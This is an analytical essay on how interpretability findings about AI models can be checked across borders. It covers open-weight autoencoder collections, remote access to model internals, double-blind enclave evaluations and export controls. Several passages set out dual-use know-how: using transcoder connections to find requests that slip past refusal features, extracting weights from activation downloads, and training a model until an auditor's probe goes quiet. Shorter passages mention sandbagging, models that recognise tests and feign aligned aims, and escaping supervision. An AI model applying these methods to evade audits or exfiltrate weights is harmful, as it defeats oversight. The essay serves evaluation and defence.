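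The evidence comes from a new tool, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures the average effect of an activation on the model's later outputs across many contexts. If moving the activations by 0.1 in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.2 in one text and 0.4 in another, the average effect is 3 per unit. The lens therefore associates that direction with a readiness to output "spider", even when the model is about to output something else.

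Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of representations that the lens identifies. They report that a model can describe the contents of the J-space, hold a concept there on request, and use the space for reasoning steps that it does not write out.

Anthropic published the paper with a summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), and a set of invited responses, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Claude's weights stayed private, but outsiders can try the lens on other models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open one. This is a reasonable first test of the tool, but far from a replication of all the paper's claims.

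In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, one of the invited responses, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) recount several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic before publication, a kind of exchange that the circuit-tracing papers had not described. The two are neuroscientists in Paris who helped develop the theory that inspired Anthropic's report, and the report changed partly in response to their questions. Foreign experts could therefore raise doubts while Anthropic could still look for answers inside the model. But Anthropic chose the experts and held the model, so the experts still had to trust the results they received.

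### What a closed-model artefact would disclose

Publishing the transcoder for Haiku would let outsiders examine much more of the evidence, but it would also disclose a good deal about the model. Haiku's dimensions are private, but Meta has published those of Llama 3 70B, which can stand in for it. That model has 80 layers and 8,192 activation dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features for one of these layers has an encoder and a decoder with 8,192 × 131,072 numbers each. Together that makes about 2.1 billion parameters. Anyone who opens the file can read off the layer's width, 8,192, from the shape of the tables. If they also know the number of layers, they can estimate the size of the model. A common rule of thumb, 12 × layers × width², gives 64 billion parameters here, not far from the true 70 billion. (The rule fails for models that divide their parameters among many specialised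 sub-networks.)

Transcoders disclose more because they imitate the MLP blocks, and these hold most of the weights. In Llama 3 70B each block has three tables of 8,192 × 28,672 weights, so the 80 blocks contain 3 × 8,192 × 28,672 × 80 = 56.4 billion parameters, or about 80% of the model. With 131,072 features per layer, the files would compare as follows:

| Artefact | Numbers in the file | What a recipient would learn |
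|---|---|---|
| Probe for one layer | 8,192 | The layer's width and one direction |
| Sparse autoencoder for one layer | 2.1 billion | The width and the layer's features |
| Ordinary transcoders for all layers | 172 billion | The width, the depth, and an approximation of every MLP block |
| Cross-layer transcoder for all layers | 3.6 trillion | The same, with one feature able to stand for work spread over many layers |

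The cross-layer transcoder is about 50 times as large as the model because each feature has a separate set of output weights for every layer it writes to.

A recipient could not simply run any of these files as a language model, because they would lack the attention layers and the tables that convert between words and activations, and the approximation is still poor. This protection weakens as interpretability improves, because a transcoder accurate enough for a foreign government to trust as an explanation would also be a better copy of the blocks it explains.

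The connections between features may be the more immediate problem. Anyone with a cross-layer transcoder can estimate how strongly one feature drives another by multiplying the first feature's output numbers by the second's input numbers and adding up the products. Anthropic used such connections to see which specific categories of harm feed Haiku's "harmful requests" features. An attacker with the transcoder file could look for categories that barely connect to those features and try requests from those categories on the public model.

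Many of the leads would be false. Ameisen and colleagues found that large connections often join features that are never active together, and separating these from the real ones requires statistics collected by running the model. The attacker would have to sort them by trial and error, which is slower but still possible.

### Checking a finding about a closed model

A reader abroad can check part of the work on Haiku. The interactive graphs show texts that activate each feature, so the reader can object that a label doesn't fit or that a group of features makes no sense. But they cannot choose a new prompt, train a second transcoder, or suppress a feature and see what happens.

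Labels are harder to judge from published examples than they look. For simple addition, Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that they had mislabelled several features. They had thought one feature responded to sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They made this mistake while looking at the kind of examples that outsiders see, and outsiders cannot run the experiment that corrected it.

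Outside researchers are already building on such findings. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) uses Haiku's graph for a medical question about a pregnant patient with symptoms of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. The paper treats the graph, which it notes is only approximate, as evidence that the model reached its answer in a way that resembles understanding. If Anthropic's reading of the graph is mistaken, the paper's argument rests on that mistake. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability claims to be both falsifiable and reproducible, but no one outside the company can falsify or reproduce a claim about Haiku.

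Defenders of this kind of publication can reply that replication on open-weight models tests the method. If circuit tracing gives sensible answers on Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and experiments inside those models confirm them, there is less reason to doubt its answers on Haiku. This is a good reply for the Dallas example, because different models seem to solve that problem in much the same way, and it would be rather surprising if Haiku were the exception.

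Replication on an open-weight model provides much weaker evidence when a finding depends on how one company trained one model, such as the way Haiku recognises a harmful request. Another model may have learned to refuse differently, so neither a successful nor a failed replication would be strong evidence about Haiku. An open-weight substitute helps least with the findings that a foreign government would most want to check, such as a hidden trigger in a particular model.

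Querying the closed model doesn't reveal how it reaches an answer. Anyone with access can ask Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, but the answer will be "Austin" whether the model first identifies the state as Texas or recalls a memorized answer.

Anthropic could make its findings easier to check without releasing the model. Outsiders could choose the prompts, and Anthropic could publish the graphs and its predictions before running the interventions, then report every result, including the roughly three-quarters of cases in which the graph explains little. This would prevent Anthropic from selecting only flattering examples. Readers would still have to trust that Anthropic ran the experiments and reported them honestly, unless they could run approved tests themselves or obtain some technical proof of the result.

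## Open-weight models as a shared object of study

A researcher who doubts a claim about an open-weight model can download the model and repeat the experiment, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with Haiku. Loke and Casper (2026), in The Wire China, see this as a reason for the United States and China to begin their cooperation on AI with open-weight models. Researchers anywhere can inspect such a model, so neither country has to trust the other's account of it. Loke and Casper are concerned with government rules, but interpretability researchers in the two countries have worked on the same models since at least 2024.

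### Four public collections

An open-weight model is free to download, but the tools for interpreting it are expensive to train. To make *Gemma Scope*, Google DeepMind used more than a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, and stored over 20 million gigabytes of activations. Few universities could afford to do this, but they can use *Gemma Scope* because Google DeepMind published it.

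In October 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a similar collection for an American model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The team trained 256 artefacts, covering four positions in each of the model's 32 layers in two sizes. They hoped the collection would give researchers a "common language". In December 2025 Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers its newer Gemma 3 models. In May 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of autoencoders for its own Qwen models.

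| Collection | Models | Artefacts | Features in each | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2: all layers of 2B and 9B, some of 27B | Over 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting variants | 16,000 to 1 million | CC BY 4.0 |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 192 autoencoders, 64 transcoders | 33,000 or 131,000 | Free download |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Autoencoders and transcoders for every layer | 16,000 to 1 million | CC BY 4.0 |
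| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters | 544 autoencoders | 33,000 to 131,000 | Alibaba's own licence |

The Llama Scope files contain about 172 billion numbers, more than 20 times as many as the model they describe. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* announcement (2025) gives a total of more than a trillion for the newer Gemma collection.

CC BY 4.0 lets anyone copy and adapt the artefacts as long as they credit the maker. Alibaba's terms are more restrictive. Qwen's model card refers to a custom licence, and *Qwen-Scope* adds a statement that forbids using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's capabilities for non-scientific purposes, or to produce content that violates "socialist core values". Users who break these rules lose their authorisation, and Alibaba reserves the right to interpret the statement. A safety tester might well suppress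 a feature to see whether the model then writes forbidden text. That is probably scientific research, but a foreign government's lawyers may not want to depend on Alibaba agreeing.

### Use across borders

The best record of this exchange is Neuronpedia, the public website that also hosts circuit tracing. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it, and its funders include Anthropic. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and other directions from organizations including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Fudan and Alibaba.

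A single entry can combine work from China and the United States. DeepSeek made a small reasoning model by training Meta's Llama on answers from its own model R1, Fudan trained autoencoders for the result, and Neuronpedia put them online. People outside Alibaba have also contributed tools for its Qwen models. Adam Karvonen and David Chanin have each contributed autoencoders, and Anthropic's fellows have contributed transcoders.

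Other researchers have also tested the collections against one another. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates those from Google DeepMind, Fudan and Alibaba. One Gemma Scope autoencoder that used about 38 features at a time left 22.6% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a version that used about 76 left 18.6%. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's figure for its Haiku transcoder in this way.

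The same paper notes that Alibaba left out extremely large activations during training but did not give the exact cutoff, so another team can't reproduce its autoencoders precisely. Alibaba and Google DeepMind also trained theirs on private text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) partly fixes this for Qwen3 with new autoencoders trained on a public dataset. They cover the chat versions of the models, whereas Alibaba had mostly used the base versions, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. With a closed model, outsiders could only have asked the developer to do this work.

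Governments also test each other's open-weight models. Loke and Casper report that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested DeepSeek's models for unsafe behaviour, using American models as the benchmark.

Political barriers have slowed this exchange less than one might expect. China blocks Hugging Face, the largest Western site for open models, yet Loke and Casper report that 41% of the models people download from it come from Chinese companies. Alibaba put Qwen-Scope on both Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese site. According to Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, the platform's code and data carry the permissive MIT licence, so a Chinese university could run its own copy if it lost access to the original.

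### What carries over to another model

Studying open-weight models helps with closed models only if the lessons also apply to closed models. Methods, findings and artefacts differ a good deal in how well they transfer.

Methods travel best. Deng and colleagues describe one for a fault called code-switching, in which a model suddenly writes a few words in the wrong language. To find the features responsible for Chinese, they gave each feature s a score

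v_s = μ_s − γ_s

where μ_s is its average activation on Chinese text and γ_s its average on text in other languages. A feature that averages 6 on Chinese and 0.5 elsewhere scores 5.5. They then trained the model with an extra penalty that applied whenever a high-scoring feature rose above its usual level on text in another language.

The method was tested on five models from three families (Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3) for reducing unwanted Chinese, Russian and Korean in their answers. In most cases, it cut the unwanted language by more than half, but the benefit varied even within one family. With the larger of two training sets, unwanted Chinese fell from 0.81% of answers to 0.22% in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only from 0.96% to 0.66% in the 8-billion-parameter one. The method should therefore also run on a closed model, but anyone who applies it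 there would need to measure again how well it works.

In the same experiments, the Chinese feature grew stronger in all five models over the words before an unexpected switch. A developer of a closed model could check for a similar rise, but would first have to find that model's Chinese feature, as Deng and colleagues did for each of theirs. Feature number 6159, for example, represents Chinese in one Qwen model, but that number can't be used to find the Chinese feature in Llama.

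A finding can also mislead a recipient who gets only the main result. Deng and colleagues found features whose activation rose sharply when Qwen3-8B got stuck repeating itself, and amplifying these features made it repeat itself more. An alarm based on them would often go off when nothing was wrong, because the features were also active when the model repeated a question at the user's request.

Artefacts such as trained autoencoders are the hardest to transfer between models. He et al. trained their autoencoders on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and tested 64 of them on the chat version with 4,000 real conversations. They replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. For one autoencoder in a middle layer, the prediction error rose by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model. The other autoencoders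 also worked well on the chat model, except in the last layer. He et al. warn that the smaller increase doesn't mean the autoencoder suits the chat model better, since predictions on conversations may be less sensitive to this replacement.

McDougall and colleagues relied on the same similarity between base and chat models when they made artefacts for the chat versions of Gemma 3. They started from the base versions' autoencoders and continued training them on conversations, citing earlier Google DeepMind work in which most features had not needed replacing.

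These cases are favourable because a chat model starts out as a copy of its base model. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, by contrast, were trained separately. Both have layers 4,096 numbers wide, so a program would load a Llama autoencoder into Qwen without an error, but the output would almost certainly be meaningless. A Llama artefact could still be useful for a closed model that a company has built by retraining Llama. Whoever holds that model's weights could try the public autoencoder before paying for a new one.

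### Do different models learn the same features?

If different models learn similar features, a catalogue of features from Gemma or Qwen would be a fair guide to what a closed model contains. Work by Wang and colleagues from 2024, cited by He and colleagues, suggests that autoencoder features reveal similarities between different kinds of model more accurately than single neurons do.

Measuring the similarity is difficult because the autoencoder influences the result. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a test on Qwen3-8B with two autoencoders, one trained on a hundredth of the other's data. By the paper's measure, the model kept 98.4% of its performance when it ran on reconstructions from the autoencoder with less training data, and 98.9% with the other's. The two are nearly interchangeable by that measure, but according to the paper's subtitle, such agreement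 "does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

Comparisons between an open-weight and a closed model need to account for the fact that two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features. Suppose two autoencoders for the same open-weight model share 45% of their features, and an autoencoder for the closed model shares 35% with either of them. The 35% alone would not show that the models are mostly different, because even the two autoencoders for the same model differ on more than half of their features. Gemma Scope 2 includes some autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point, which researchers can use to measure this ordinary disagreement before attributing a difference to the models.

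Whether a feature is found also depends on the size of the autoencoder. In one layer of Llama, He and colleagues found a feature specific to Brexit, but only with the larger of their two autoencoders. The closest match at the smaller size was a general feature for historical movements. If a government reported that its closed model has no feature for some dangerous topic, a foreign expert would want to know how large an autoencoder the government had used.

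The two kinds of autoencoder that He and colleagues tried on the same layer learned features far more similar than chance would produce. In the Dallas example, Haiku, Gemma and Llama took much the same steps. Together, these results make it reasonable to expect some overlap between open-weight and closed models, but they are not enough to predict that a particular feature will appear in both.

### The gap between open-weight and closed models

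Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones vary with the measure used. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the gap at about four months. Estimates based on common benchmarks range from 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability.

These figures describe the strongest open-weight models, whereas interpretability researchers mostly study much smaller ones. The largest model in the four collections has 35 billion parameters. Neuronpedia lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and services such as the National Deep Inference Fabric let researchers study models too large for their own computers. But a complete set of artefacts for a leading open-weight model would cost far more than Gemma Scope did. The artefacts also arrive late. Google DeepMind published the Gemma 3 collection in December 2025, and by October 2026 Neuronpedia was already listing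 Gemma 4 models. The lag in practice is therefore longer than four months.

Some behaviour may not appear in small models. The Gemma Scope 2 announcement gives this as a reason for covering the 27-billion-parameter model, and cites a model of that size that helped find a possible new approach to treating cancer. For safety, the worry is that abilities that let a model escape supervision may also appear only in larger models. A model that recognises a test can hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or pretend to share its developer's aims. Advanced hacking may be another such ability, and Loke and Casper cite Anthropic's closed model Mythos as a sign that frontier models already pose serious hacking risks.

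Researchers can plant some of these behaviours in an open-weight model and practise finding them, though the same reservation applies as for the sleeper agent. Waiting a few months for open-weight models to catch up doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an equally capable model from another developer may lack the behaviour.

### Does this research encourage risky releases?

Critics of open weights can object that this research depends on something dangerous. Loke and Casper, who favour cooperation on open-weight models, acknowledge that anyone can alter them with little or no oversight. They cite research in which people with limited computing power made open models more capable and directed them towards harm, including in biology and hacking. If governments and scientists praise a company for releasing a model for research, other companies have another reason to publish their weights.

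The usual reply to concerns about misuse is that the models are already public. An attacker who wants to misuse Llama can retrain it today, and a set of labelled features adds little to that ability. Not studying the model would leave the danger unchanged and deprive defenders of what they could learn.

This is convincing for models that are already out, but the artefacts have uses beyond safety. Deng and colleagues present their autoencoders as tools for developing better models. In one experiment, they steered a model into repeating itself and used the results as bad examples in training, a technique any rival can copy. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 82.4 on a multilingual mathematics test, compared with 77.6 after ordinary training of the same kind, although it became slightly worse at following instructions. The autoencoders also improved safety training. When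 Deng and colleagues used features to choose what 4,000 artificial training examples should cover, the model's safety score was 77.75%, compared with 72% for the same number of examples made without that guidance.

The reply is much weaker for unreleased models. A developer deciding whether to release a more dangerous model can't argue that it is already public, and the benefit to researchers abroad would have to outweigh the risks of a release that nobody can reverse. The existing models are probably enough for developing and comparing methods. A stronger open-weight model would help most in studying behaviours that the small ones lack, and those tend to be the behaviours that make its release risky.

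## Remote access to a model's internals

Remote access to a model's internals would let researchers abroad study a strong model without anyone publishing its weights. Researchers already use this kind of access with open-weight models. With closed models, the trials that developers have described in detail involved only prompts and answers.

### How the National Deep Inference Fabric works

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Bau directs at Northeastern University in Boston, was created to address a shortage of computing power rather than the secrecy of model weights. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, although much better open-weight models were available by then. Hardware is part of the reason, since a model with 530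 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory. NDIF keeps large models loaded so that many researchers can share them.

An experiment goes through these steps:

1. The researcher writes it in Python with the NNsight library. At first nothing runs. NNsight only records the operations as a graph, which lists the activations to read, the calculations to do with them, and the values to write back into the model.
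2. NNsight turns the graph into a text file and sends it to NDIF. To do this, the researcher needs a description of the model's structure from Hugging Face, where the model's provider decides who may download it.
3. The server passes the graph to the right model and runs the two together. The graph can't contain loops, so an experiment can't use a late layer's activations to change the earlier layers that produced them.
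4. The server sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

In one example, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in layer 16 to 10. This makes the model produce a word with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth". The server returns the model's scores for every possible next word, and the researcher's computer picks the highest. With a secret model, the server could pick the word itself and return only that.

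Keeping the calculations on the server also makes them faster. Petals, an older system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, sends activations to the researcher and back whenever an experiment changes them. NDIF avoids these transfers. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, it was faster than loading the model on a dedicated machine once the model had about three billion parameters.

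NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator called FLUX.1-Schnell, and researchers can request other open models. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds the service, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes it as a service for American researchers. Researchers outside the US have also worked with the software. *NNsight and NDIF* had co-authors at two German universities, and a team supervised from Ansbach and Heilbronn later tested a European version, *eDIF* (2025), with technical advice from Bau's group.

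### Extending the system to closed models

Bau and colleagues want the same arrangement for closed models. Outsiders would run their own code inside the secure network that holds the weights, and the company could monitor what they do and limit how much they download.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also call this technically feasible, but a company would have to do more than install NDIF. NDIF gives each user a copy of the parameters to work with, so that nobody can damage the shared model. This suits weights that anyone can download, but a company with a closed model would also have to stop users from reading the copy. Outsiders would also need to know the model's structure to specify which layer to read, and Anthropic didn't even publish the number of layers in Haiku.

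### How much could leak

Suppose a closed model has the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers and 8,192 activations per layer, and stores each number in 16 bits, or two bytes. One token's activations then take up

8,192 × 80 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 MB. The weights are 70 billion numbers of two bytes each, which makes 140 GB. Dividing one by the other gives about 107,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. A researcher who downloaded the activations for that much text would have a file as large as the model.

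Other kinds of output are far smaller:

| What comes back | What the evaluator can do with it | Size | Number that add up to 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe's yes or no | Learn whether a known pattern is present | 1 bit | 1.1 trillion |
| A probe's score | Compare prompts and choose a threshold | 2 bytes | 70 billion |
| A written answer of 500 tokens | Judge the model's behaviour | About 1 kB | About 130 million |
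| One token's activations at one layer | Build new probes for that layer | 16 kB | 8.5 million |
| One token's activations at all layers | Search for where a pattern arises | 1.3 MB | 107,000 |
| The weights | Anything, including retraining | 140 GB | 1 |

These sizes are upper limits on what the recipient can learn about the weights. If the company has sent out one gigabyte, the recipient can't have learned more than one gigabyte of information about them, whatever the analysis. The recipient may be able to reconstruct far less than the limit allows. For example, a popular chatbot sends out far more than 130 million answers without giving its weights away, and a researcher who ran one token 107,000 times would download 140 GB but learn no more than from the first 1.3 MB.

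But some downloads give away weights with no waste at all. Take a step that multiplies two activations by a table of four weights:

W = [2, −1; 0.5, 3]

If the researcher can set the input, two requests are enough to recover every weight. An input of (1, 0) gives the output (2, 0.5), which is the table's first column, and an input of (0, 1) gives (−1, 3), which is the second.

The last table in each of Llama's MLP blocks works the same way, except that it turns 28,672 numbers into 8,192. Someone who could set its input freely would need 28,672 requests and 470 MB of downloads to copy it. Even if changes to the model are blocked, a researcher who can read both the table's input and its output on enough varied text can solve for the weights as simultaneous equations. This takes about 4.5 times as much data, and rounding makes the copy slightly inexact. Activations taken only between whole layers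 are harder to exploit because each layer contains attention and other steps that don't reduce to one multiplication.

A company would therefore need to restrict which activations a request may read or change, and to limit the total volume. That limit should be well below the size of the model, because many models still work tolerably when each weight is cut from 16 bits to 4. At that precision the whole file is 35 GB, the same size as the activations for about 27,000 tokens.

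Bau and colleagues don't suggest a figure for the limit. At 10 MB a day, downloading 140 GB would take 38 years. A hundred accounts working together could do it in 140 days, so the company would have to apply a single limit to related users. Ten megabytes a day is more than enough for some research but too little for other kinds. It covers five million probe scores, but only about 600 tokens' activations at a single layer. When Anthropic checked an addition feature on all 10,000 sums, the results for that feature would have fitted into 20 kB.

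Doing more of the work on the server greatly reduces the data a researcher has to download. To build a probe from 2,000 prompts, a researcher could download one list of activations per prompt, 33 MB in all, or have the server compute the averages and send back a single 16 kB direction. A sparse autoencoder would have to stay on the server after training, because one with 131,072 features takes up 4.3 GB even for a single layer.

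### Hiding the test from the developer

These measures protect the developer, but an evaluator may also need to keep its tests secret, because a developer that knows the test questions can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. Similarly, a developer that knew which direction an auditor's interpretability probe reads could train the model until the probe stopped responding, whether or not the behaviour had changed.

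More than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies, addressed remote access to a model's internals in a set of research priorities that followed a May 2026 meeting in Singapore. Their ideal for outside audits is "double-blindness", in which the evaluator has no direct access to the model's parameters and the developer can't find out exactly which tests the evaluator runs. They think this can be done securely, but that what developers have put in place falls short of what is possible. They leave open which level of access each kind of evaluation needs.

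NDIF alone can't provide this, since whoever runs the server can read every experiment. The most developed proposal uses a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the machine's owner. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip encrypts all of the enclave's memory with a new temporary key. It also computes and signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.

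Anyone with the software's source code can build it, recompute the fingerprint and compare the two. If they match, and the signature belongs to a genuine chip, the outsider knows which program will handle the data. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both inspect a short program that compares two numbers, prints the name of the richer person and deletes everything. They check the fingerprint before typing in their balances.

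A model test is harder, because the program itself may contain secrets. The developer doesn't want to show how its model runs, and the evaluator may want to hide how it scores the answers. The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code, while the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list would include adding two tables of numbers, for example, but not sending a message over the internet. This controls where the data can go, but the two sides would still have to agree on the size of the result, because hidden code that is allowed to return a million numbers could return a million weights.

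### Trials with closed models

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, ran an early trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the trial used GPT-2, a public model, in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential tests. The partners came from two countries, but the trial involved no secrets from either side.

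In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced trials with real secrets. According to Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, the aim was to stop models from seeing test questions in advance. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight closed model, and two organisations tested it separately:

- AVERI, a non-profit institute for evaluating AI, used unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. AVERI's staff judged the answers.
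- The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. In the Singapore trial, a government body thus tested a foreign company's closed model without showing the company its questions. But Singapore received only the model's answers. *Double Blind Evals* reports no activations and no safety scores, so the trials are evidence that the procedure can work, but outsiders learn almost nothing about Gemini from them.

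Reading activations would have required more from Google. The evaluators' prompts went to Google's own server program inside the enclave, which ran the model. An evaluator's code would have had to connect to that program to read activations, and Google had not made all of that program's code available for inspection.

Trask and colleagues write that many evaluators need and receive a model's weights for high-stakes work such as reading and steering activations. They don't name these evaluators, and they add that this access tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. It is hard to find a named case from 2025 or 2026 in which an outside evaluator, let alone a foreign one, examined the activations of a closed model. Some regulators can demand access by law, but everyone else needs the developer's consent.

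### What the safeguards cost the researcher

In the 2024 trial, writing and approving one computation took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, including 71 seconds of machine time. This is quick for a single test of a finished model, but interpretability researchers usually run many experiments, using each result to decide what to try next. At that pace, a hundred experiments a week would take about 45 hours of discussion and approval.

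Approving a type of experiment once would save most of this time. A company could allow any probe at a given layer but return only the scores, and the researcher could then change the prompts and the direction freely. Unexpected discoveries would become less likely, though, because someone who sees only the scores of a known probe won't notice that a different feature was behind the behaviour.

Logging takes the researcher almost no time but may reveal the test to the company. In the 2024 trial, both sides could check a shared record of everything that happened in the project. A log like this helps a company notice someone extracting a table column by column, which is hard to spot from any single request. But if the log contains prompts and probe directions, the company can also see what the evaluator is looking for, and an academic may not want a competitor to read about an unpublished idea.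 Recording only the type of each operation and the number of bytes returned would protect the evaluator better, but it would make misuse harder to recognise.

Researchers can avoid downloads altogether by visiting the developer's premises, where they work on the company's machines and take home only what it has cleared. This could allow much freer exploration, since the raw activations never leave the building. However, foreign researchers may need a visa, and visitors have to work under the company's supervision without their usual tools and colleagues. Another team that doubts the result would also have to visit, so this is a poor way to get many independent replications.

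With fairly narrow access, the foreign team could do much to check the first team's claim about the warning sign that precedes insecure code. It could submit 1,000 new prompts and get back 1,000 probe scores, or 2 kB of data. It could then have the server delete the direction from the activations and report how often the model still wrote the security hole. This would put the claim through a test that the first team didn't choose. If the claim failed, the foreign team would probably want to search the activations more broadly, and would have to ask for more access.

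### Can the two sides trust the enclave?

Trask and colleagues acknowledged after the 2024 trial that researchers had broken earlier enclaves, for example by disturbing the hardware or measuring side effects of its work. They argue that these failures helped the technology mature. Large models create new openings for attack because they run on many chips that have to exchange data, and the timing of the messages could reveal something about the model. A developer with the enclave in its own building also has more opportunity to tamper with the hardware than a partner on another continent does.

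Even a perfect enclave requires its user to trust that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer won't work together against them. Trask and colleagues admit that nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers of the chip's software, but point out that these layers are the same for every customer, so the operator of a machine can't use them to target one victim. This is more reassuring for AVERI than for a Chinese ministry, because the chips in these trials came from American companies and an American government could put pressure on the manufacturer and the cloud provider at once. An American developer would presumably have the same concern about an enclave made in China. Nuclear inspectors have also struggled with the question of who builds the measuring device.

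The Gemini trials required evaluators to trust Google more than the design calls for. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the service that checked the enclave's signatures. Part of the system's software also couldn't be rebuilt independently. The evaluators couldn't inspect everything because Google judged it too much work to replace all of its private code with open components. Google told AVERI about this limit, and AVERI accepted it. None of this suggests that Google looked at the prompts, but an evaluator who must trust Google for the result of the signature check gains less over an ordinary contract than a cryptographic check would seem to offer.

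An enclave also doesn't prove which model the developer loaded into it. A company could load a specially cautious version and sell a different one to the public, and the software fingerprint would look the same. The enclave could also record a fingerprint of the weights, and the company would then have to show that the machines serving its customers have the same one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could confirm that a test ran on the relevant model without revealing the model's details. Until something like this exists, an evaluator can compare the enclave's answers with those of the public service, which would expose a crude substitution but perhaps not a careful one.

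The remaining obstacle is engineering. Encryption slows the computation by less than 5%, but the Gemini trials used a machine with a single H100 chip and 80 GB of memory. The 140 GB model in the example above would not fit on it, and the largest models need many such machines working together. Trask and colleagues name clusters of these machines as the next step, along with software that hides the model's structure from the evaluator. OpenMined and its partners had already suggested NNsight for hiding the structure after the 2024 trial. Combining NNsight with a secure cluster would let an evaluator run an experiment on a closed model's activations without revealing the experiment to the developer. The rules on reading and changing activations would have to be in place from the start, because an enclave that hides the experiment from the developer would also hide an attempt to copy the weights.

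## Export controls, access rights and competition law

A secure server can protect model weights, but a company that gives foreign researchers access to one still has to know whether its government counts that access as an export. US law matters most here because American companies hold most of the leading closed models. The law is fairly clear about published research but not about remote access, and in June 2026 the US government used that ambiguity to cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models.

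### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department created an export control, numbered 4E091, on the weights of certain closed AI models. The control was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with advanced chips. The Bureau, which runs US export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, feared that such models could help non-experts make weapons and support cyberattacks.

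The control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A common rule of thumb puts the training of a language model at six operations per parameter for each token of text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵,

or a little over a third of the threshold. Llama would have been exempt anyway, because the rule left out open-weight models of any size. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also left out closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, even above the threshold. The control would therefore have shrunk from below as open-weight models improved.

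However, the rule also covered weights produced abroad in data centres that used controlled chips, including fine-tuned or compressed versions. Companies based in the US and certain allied countries could send weights to most destinations without a licence, but only to facilities that met strict security conditions.

One of those conditions addressed the risk that remote internal access could leak the weights. The operator had to set a maximum output rate for every interface to the weights. If someone could extract the weights within six months at that rate, the operator could offer only a narrow, well-defined interface, such as ordinary prompting. For the 140 GB model in the earlier example, the threshold is about 770 MB a day. A server that returned only probe scores would stay far below that, but one that let researchers download activations freely would not.

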